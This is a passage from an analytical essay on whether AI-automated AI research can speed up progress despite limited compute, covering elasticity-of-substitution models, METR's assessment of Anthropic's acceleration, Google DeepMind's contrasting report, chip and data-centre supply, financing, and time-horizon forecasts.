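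More compute and better algorithms could plausibly account for a fall of this size. With the exponent from the Chinchilla formula, reducing loss from 0.90 to 0.761 would require about 3 times the effective compute if the floor were zero, 6 times if it were 0.3 and nearly 60 times if it were 0.6. These estimates are rough, because OpenAI doesn't know the floor and the exponent comes from models trained mostly on ordinary text instead of code. But a company could achieve even a 60-fold increase by combining two years of better methods with a much larger training run. We can't determine from the loss curve alone how much each contributed.

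OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only partly to automation. This is fairly credible, because OpenAI warns in the same post that AI could soon transform pretraining research, and crediting automation with more of the acceleration would have strengthened that warning.

The timing also suggests that AI assistance did not start the acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, the company's agents succeeded 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. The trend in loss had already changed by February, and researchers must have developed the methods that changed it even earlier, with weaker agents. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's capabilities, quotes a similar account from Anthropic, which said that the gains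 it could identify in that model were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the researchers involved but kept the technical details secret.

AI may be contributing more to the latest models. OpenAI says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to their design.

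## Whether AI that does AI research can make up for limited compute

If AI helps design its successors, a developer might get much more capability out of the chips it already owns. Better algorithms would then provide some of the gains that have so far come from extra compute, and a shortage of chips would slow AI progress less than past trends imply. The main doubt is whether research can speed up without more computing power for experiments.

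### The feedback loop

The argument that AI research could speed itself up has four steps:

1. AI systems can do a growing share of the work of AI researchers, such as writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas.
2. A company can run many copies of such a system, so its research labour can grow much faster than it could through hiring.
3. More research labour produces better algorithms sooner.
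4. Better algorithms produce AI that is more capable and cheaper to run, which adds to the research labour again.

A company might have enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If the copies find a method that halves the compute each one needs, the same chips can run 20,000. If those 20,000 copies find the next halving faster than the 10,000 found the first, progress speeds up without the company buying more chips.

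Writers often call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term because people use it inconsistently, sometimes so broadly that it covers almost any technology. They ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

The first step is already partly true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. According to Anthropic figures cited in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, still under human supervision.

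But full automation would not guarantee an acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that ideas may become harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of improvements that a developer can make only once: removing duplicated text from the training data, and correcting the balance between model size and data. If each halving in the example takes three times as much research as the one before, twice as many researchers will take one and a half times as long to find the next one.

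The other obstacle is that experiments require compute. An AI system can suggest a thousand new training methods in an afternoon, but the developer needs compute to test them. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was discovering promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", but testing 10 ideas still means running 10 experiments.

### How far labour can replace experiments

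Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A simple one for AI research is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where F is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, human or artificial. The number ρ determines how easily one input can stand in for the other. It is usual to convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and having a lot of one is of limited use without the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

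Suppose K and L both start at 1, so F is also 1, and AI then multiplies research labour by ten while experiment compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula gives 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Adding more labour shrinks the second term in the denominator towards zero, but the first term stays at ½, so output always stays below twice its starting level. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which gives about 3.2. At σ = 2, it gives about 4.3.

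| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 10 times the labour and twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 5.2 |

A company that already has ten times the labour gets 83% more research from doubling its experiment compute if σ is 0.5, but only 21% more if σ is 2. So if labour and compute are complements (σ below 1), automating research makes chips more valuable to a developer.

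Complementarity still allows a large speed-up. The ceiling on output depends heavily on σ, and at σ = 0.8 it would be 16 times the starting level. The weights of one half are arbitrary, and a field where experiments mattered less would have a higher ceiling.

### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had divided their resources between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. They started with a model of how algorithms improve:

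yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research output from a formula like the one above, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

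Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI fully replaces human researchers and that compute stays fixed. Whether progress explodes depends on σ. The right-hand column uses hypothetical values of φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.8, with equal weights on labour and compute.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.3, so no explosion |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + ½λ > 1 | 0.7, so no explosion |
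| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1, so an explosion |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research output, and progress can explode only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

To estimate σ, they assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want to do. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the ratio of compute to researchers should rise by about σ times 10%. Across 27 yearly observations of the four companies, this method gives σ = 2.58. At that value, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and a software-driven explosion would be possible.

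Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the company's largest models. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding labour without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

The answers differ because a unit of calculation became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. If the price of a FLOP halves and the largest training runs grow tenfold, a run at the new size costs five times as much as one at the old size did. Companies shifted their spending towards compute throughout the period. If they wanted calculation, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as people do when it can replace something else. If they wanted large experiments, they were spending a growing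 share of their money on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs they were trying to compare. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%.

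There is still some reason to prefer the second version. If σ really were 2.58 for plain compute, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, but it changed the answer completely. However, the second version assumes that researchers never get better at learning from small experiments. If they can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many on the same chips as they could at full size. AI that was better than people at designing and interpreting small experiments could raise that number further. Scale-dependent algorithms would make this harder, because a small run may not reveal their benefits.

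*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the more pessimistic view. In its model, spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, and time horizons grow in proportion to compute. The model assumes that software alone can't cause an explosion, so it can show what would follow if compute is essential to research, but it can't be evidence that compute is essential.

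### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Research labour could be a bottleneck as well as experiment compute. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) sets compute aside and examines whether AI labour could replace human labour quickly enough. Earlier models treated research labour as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

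Tadepalli instead separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, the company gets more and more work done on the tasks AI can do but has to wait for people to do the rest. Improving only capability means spreading the same compute over more and more tasks.

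The tasks that only people can do limit research output. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how strongly research tasks depend on one another, unlimited AI labour would raise output to at most 2.1 times the human level if AI could do a quarter of the tasks, 5.9 times if it could do half, and about 370 times if it could do nine-tenths.

Acceleration can sustain itself only if both kinds of progress have a return above 1. For efficiency, that means each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double the supply of automated labour. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). At 1.07, each doubling of research multiplies the supply of labour by 2.1, which is barely enough.

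When Tadepalli drew values at random from the uncertain inputs, an explosion followed in 49% of the draws. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion followed in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. We shouldn't read 49% as the real-world chance of an explosion, because the model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers. A shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop an explosion that the model allows.

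In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used a different method and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They calculated that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, 9% gains multiply productivity by about 2.4, whereas 15% gains would multiply it by about 4. They also found signs that the figure was rising, and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

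They expect AI to help unevenly, which could produce temporary spurts of progress. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs only 55% as much compute, making it about 1.8 times as efficient overall. However much more AI improves that process, the other still needs as much compute as before. Other improvements, such as using more of each chip's capacity, can also yield only limited gains.

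### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence on how AI affects AI research in practice. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas, and headcounts.

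METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

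METR tentatively credits about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, for example, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It reached the 80% estimate partly by elimination. Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not account for how long it has lasted.

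Few people had expected such a large effect this early. In the pilot survey for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Anthropic has not reached that threshold, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

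Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. In a reply in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

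METR has some independence from Anthropic. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

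### What the finding implies about compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still account for a large part of the progress, because Anthropic's compute was growing before October 2025 and kept growing afterwards. It could have contributed steadily throughout without causing progress to speed up.

Suppose that Anthropic's compute used to grow fourfold a year and its algorithms used to improve threefold, so that effective compute grew twelvefold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of progress would require effective compute to grow 144-fold a year, the square of twelve. With compute still growing fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold a year. Compute's share of progress would then fall from 56% to 28%. If compute stopped growing and algorithms somehow kept improving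 36-fold, Anthropic's progress would be 1.4 times the old pace instead of twice.

Algorithms probably wouldn't keep improving at that rate, because experiments use compute too. METR saw no sign that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Even if METR is right, there may be no bottleneck only because Anthropic expects to have enough chips. A direct test would require a frontier developer to keep its compute fixed while it automated its research, which Anthropic did not do.

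The elasticity formula may help explain why Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. But the answers need not be wildly wrong, because with fixed experiment compute and σ = 0.5, 12 times the labour yields only 1.85 times the research. At σ = 2 it would yield 5 times the research, and we would have to explain why progress had only doubled.

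An estimate based on how much code Anthropic's staff produce is smaller. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that, under several standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before agents wrote most of it, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Doubling labour while experiment compute stays fixed would raise research output by 33% to 46% for values of σ from 0.5 to 2, so even if Kwa is right, coding agents might not have doubled progress by themselves.

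Comparing results with spending avoids some of these problems. METR has done this by testing what AI agents and people achieve per dollar on the NanoGPT speedrun. Money is a better measure here than lines of code or employees' impressions, because a company could also have spent it on hiring people or running more experiments. But the fastest entries in the speedrun train a model in under two minutes, so agents could do very well with such short experiments and still run short of compute when they need to test a method at the frontier.

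### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of 1.9 times varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or had tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests. Either explanation would weaken the case that AI caused the whole acceleration, because catching up is easier than leading and better test scores don't always mean better models.

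Toby Ord interprets the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast.

Anthropic's numbers make this plausible. The company estimated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 AECI points above the earlier trend, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, AECI would rise by about 26 points in a year. Subtracting the jump leaves about 20 points, or 1.5 times the old rate. But progress was even faster after Mythos. AECI rose by 16.4 points between Claude Fable 5, released in June, and an unreleased model whose score Anthropic published in December. That is more than the old trend added in a year. A single jump in the spring can't explain this later rise, although the newer models may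 also have come from larger training runs.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and that the scores were only the part left public. METR does say that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reason to give its judgement some weight, but it gives Ord nothing specific to answer. Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

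nostalgebraist's suggestion, that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did, is harder to dismiss. It fits the lower figure that METR got when it included other companies. It also survives METR's argument that a one-off cause would not have lasted this long. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved at a faster rate and not only by a single jump, so a company that adopted the method late could have a lasting acceleration without any help from AI researchers.

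This explanation fits late 2025 better than 2026. Reasoning training can't explain why the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models began to fall faster in April 2026, so something else must have improved pretraining. It could have been AI assistance, a larger training run or human research that happened to succeed then. This is consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered most at first and AI mattered most later. METR had internal data on reinforcement learning that could have helped to separate the explanations, but the results aren't public.

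It is also unclear how far the acceleration extends beyond tasks with clear right answers, which make up most of AECI. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could in theory get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most economically valuable work. METR's reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration include the focus on checkable tasks and the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. Rodriguez points out that scores can understate progress, since improvement on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

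Anthropic has since gone further than METR did. The company had set a threshold for stronger security and monitoring, which it would reach when AI let it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached this threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in its later filing for a stock market listing that it had, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

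### Google DeepMind's different experience

Google DeepMind, whose models compete with Anthropic's, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was already writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and organisational investment.

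This is evidence against a simple link between automated coding and faster progress. If writing code had been the main thing holding Google back, progress should have sped up once AI wrote most of it. Compute, experiments or the judgement of senior researchers may have limited progress more. The report doesn't contradict METR's finding, because the two companies have different models and may use them differently. AI could also have contributed a lot while progress stayed steady. If ideas were becoming harder to find, progress would have slowed without help, and AI may have made up the difference.

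Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, which The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant AI helping to build its successors, which doesn't require progress to accelerate, so both statements could be true. The situation may also have changed between them. Still, the October report deserves more weight on whether progress had sped up by then, because it gave measurements, while the interview gave an impression from someone with a reason to promote Gemini.

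Ramez Naam, a critic of fast forecasts, uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to argue that AI does much worse on real research than benchmarks suggest. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark, which excludes much of the mess of ordinary work. OpenAI's figures for its agents' success on research tasks support him. His argument applies less well to Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. AI can also speed up research considerably while people still handle the messy parts, but Naam's argument does make it less likely that companies will soon be able to run research without people. As long as some of the work needs people, and testing ideas needs chips, multiplying the number of AI researchers will speed up progress by a much smaller factor.

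## What slower growth in compute would mean

If automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas, AI forecasts depend on how fast the supply of chips can grow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. On a log scale, roughly three-quarters of the growth in compute comes from spending and a quarter from better chips.

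An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year (about 41% of the growth), the length of runs 1.53-fold (about 33%) and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold (about 27%).

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of compute growth to run out. A developer that trains for too long ends up with a model built on outdated methods, and Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months. Frontier runs should reach that around 2027 if their length keeps growing 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

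Adding chips faster will get harder too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. OpenAI could outgrow the industry because it started with a small share. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's AI compute and kept up those relative rates, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require world spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling each year would bring spending to $8 trillion by 2030, or around 7% of what the world economy now produces.

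If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar. That rises 1.49-fold a year, so the growth that now takes one year would take four. This matches the prediction in *Slowdown After 2028* that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

### Money, power and local opposition

Investors have been willing to lend so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom promises to cover much of the lenders' loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed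 debt but wanted 8.5% on the rest. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

The sums have since grown. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in data center commitments running to 2045, according to a Fortune report summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* compares with $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic can therefore pay the next year's bills, but later ones depend on revenue it has not yet earned. Its quarterly revenue growth had just slowed from 144% to 47%.

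These commitments don't guarantee that compute will keep growing at the recent rate, either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's compute spending at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, after growth of about fourfold a year. The $70 billion is only 1.75 times that, so Anthropic would have to buy much more to keep growing at that rate.

Lenders' confidence could also disappear quickly. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, cited by UA.News, warns that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The biggest cloud companies have less spare cash to help than before. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that these companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

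Voters are another obstacle. On 3 November 2026, people in ten US states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, and they favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes anger about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some measures last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. But many of the measures cap a site at 25 megawatts, less than the 27 megawatts that Meta's cluster for training Llama 3.1-405B needed in 2024.

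Local bans have had little effect on supply so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the November votes are more likely to affect supply from late 2028. Even then, developers may build where data centres are welcome.

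### Checking a forecast from 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. The researchers estimated the largest run that each possible bottleneck would allow by 2030:

| Bottleneck | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
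| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible, and that electrical power would be the first constraint.

The power forecast now looks too low. Its central estimate was that US AI data centres would have 30 gigawatts by 2030, of which the best-supplied company might have a third. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and projects that it will have a little over 10 in 2027, three years ahead of that estimate, though some of its sites may be delayed or outside the US.

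Individual data centres have grown quickly too. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, it could do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 21 million H100-equivalents to finish in the same time, slightly more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

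Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site with 21 million H100-equivalents would exist in early 2029. Growth may already be slowing. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months, and a site with 21 million will not exist until 2030, which is only just early enough for the forecast to be right.

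Training runs have not grown as large as the hardware allows. Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the largest run had grown fourfold a year since then, it would now be about 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was well ahead of that trend when it came out in 2025. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them. The forecast was about what would be feasible, not what companies would choose to do, so smaller runs don't contradict it.

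### Time horizons under a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues used two assumptions to estimate how a compute slowdown would affect METR's time horizons. The first is that the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute. The second is that algorithms improve according to a version of Whitfill and Wu's formula, with compute for experiments, E, as the only research input:

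dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ has the same meaning as before and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiment compute stops growing, algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The growth rate of time horizons is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. Two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, provide a partial test, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same methods. Their time horizons rose roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute gives nearly three times the horizon. The largest models had slightly shorter horizons than this relationship predicts.

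OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own compute spending has growth slowing around 2028. By one estimate, that slowdown would delay an AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% chance, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown. If the falling-off among the largest models is real, the delays would be even longer, and the delay for a one-week task would be seven years instead of two.

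Adding human researchers to the formula changes little. Halving compute growth would then slow time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But a much bigger change follows if algorithms can keep improving without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved about 3.5-fold a year. With their equation and the historical seven-month doubling time, we can compare the two cases:

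| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time if algorithms slow with compute | Doubling time if algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9-fold (past trend) | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 9 months |
| None | Lengthens indefinitely | 14 to 15 months |

So if algorithms were unaffected, time horizons would keep growing at about half their past rate even with no growth in compute. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. That would take a little over two years on the past trend and about four and a half years in the bottom right case.

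Both columns are extreme cases. The left one assumes that AI researchers can't speed up progress. The right one leaves out the experiments that algorithmic progress needs and the methods that help only in larger runs. METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against strict proportionality. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show that the right column is correct.

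Time horizons have also grown faster than their old trend of doubling every seven months. They rose from about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, a doubling time of under four months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, which would fit the old trend.

### Whether small budgets can catch up

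Diminishing returns to compute hurt whoever spends most. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that "meek" models, which developers train on a small budget that never grows, will eventually come close to the frontier. They start from a Chinchilla-style scaling law:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

Better chips and algorithms raise everyone's effective compute, by 1.4 and 2.8 times a year in their model. The frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. Suppose both developers start with $1,000 and the same methods. Their formula then gives the following:

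| Years later | Frontier's spending advantage | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because both models approach the same floor. The last row is unrealistic, since the frontier run would cost about as much as the world produces in a year. With the less favourable exponent from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

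Real data partly support the argument. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro. Their evidence on training budgets was inconclusive. They also doubt that the argument applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or on their own synthetic data, since these models may not be converging on a fixed body of human text.

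But a small difference in loss can matter a lot, as the earlier comparison of loss and ability showed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score, as long as the smaller developer's effective compute keeps growing. On a measure without a maximum, the gap generally closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and few useful measures grow that slowly.

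A model that makes an error on 1% of steps completes ten-step tasks 90% of the time, and one that makes an error on 0.1% of steps completes them 99% of the time. If their error rates later fall to 0.1% and 0.001%, their success rates rise to 99% and 99.99%, and the gap between them shrinks from nine percentage points to about one. But the length of task they can complete half the time grows from 69 to 690 steps for the first model and from 690 to 69,000 for the second, so the second model's lead on this measure grows from tenfold to a hundredfold.

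Fogelson and colleagues project the same effect onto METR's measure, starting both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023. Their published formulas give these figures:

| | Frontier, 2028 | Fixed budget, 2028 | Frontier, 2033 | Fixed budget, 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks | 96% | 69% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 50% time horizon | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

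This is meant as an illustration, not a forecast. Someone who wants an hour of routine programming done would hardly notice the difference by 2033, but someone who wants a project done that would take a person seven years would have to pay for a frontier model.

The argument also assumes that everyone gets the same algorithms, which secrecy could prevent. If the frontier's methods still improved 2.8-fold a year but everyone else's improved only 1.4-fold, the difference in loss in the $1,000 example would be 0.29 after ten years instead of 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap on bounded measures would still close eventually, as long as some progress is shared. But that could take a long time, and Mertens and colleagues' evidence that developers have their own efficient methods suggests that the problem is real.

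### A concentrated frontier and cheap older capabilities

Because AI progress depends on compute, new capabilities appear first at the few companies that can afford the experiments and the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese developers face a large hardware gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

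Meanwhile, existing AI capabilities keep getting cheaper. Fogelson and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by less than a year, and by about three months on one measure. They compare the long-run result to chess, where a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, a feat that once required a supercomputer.

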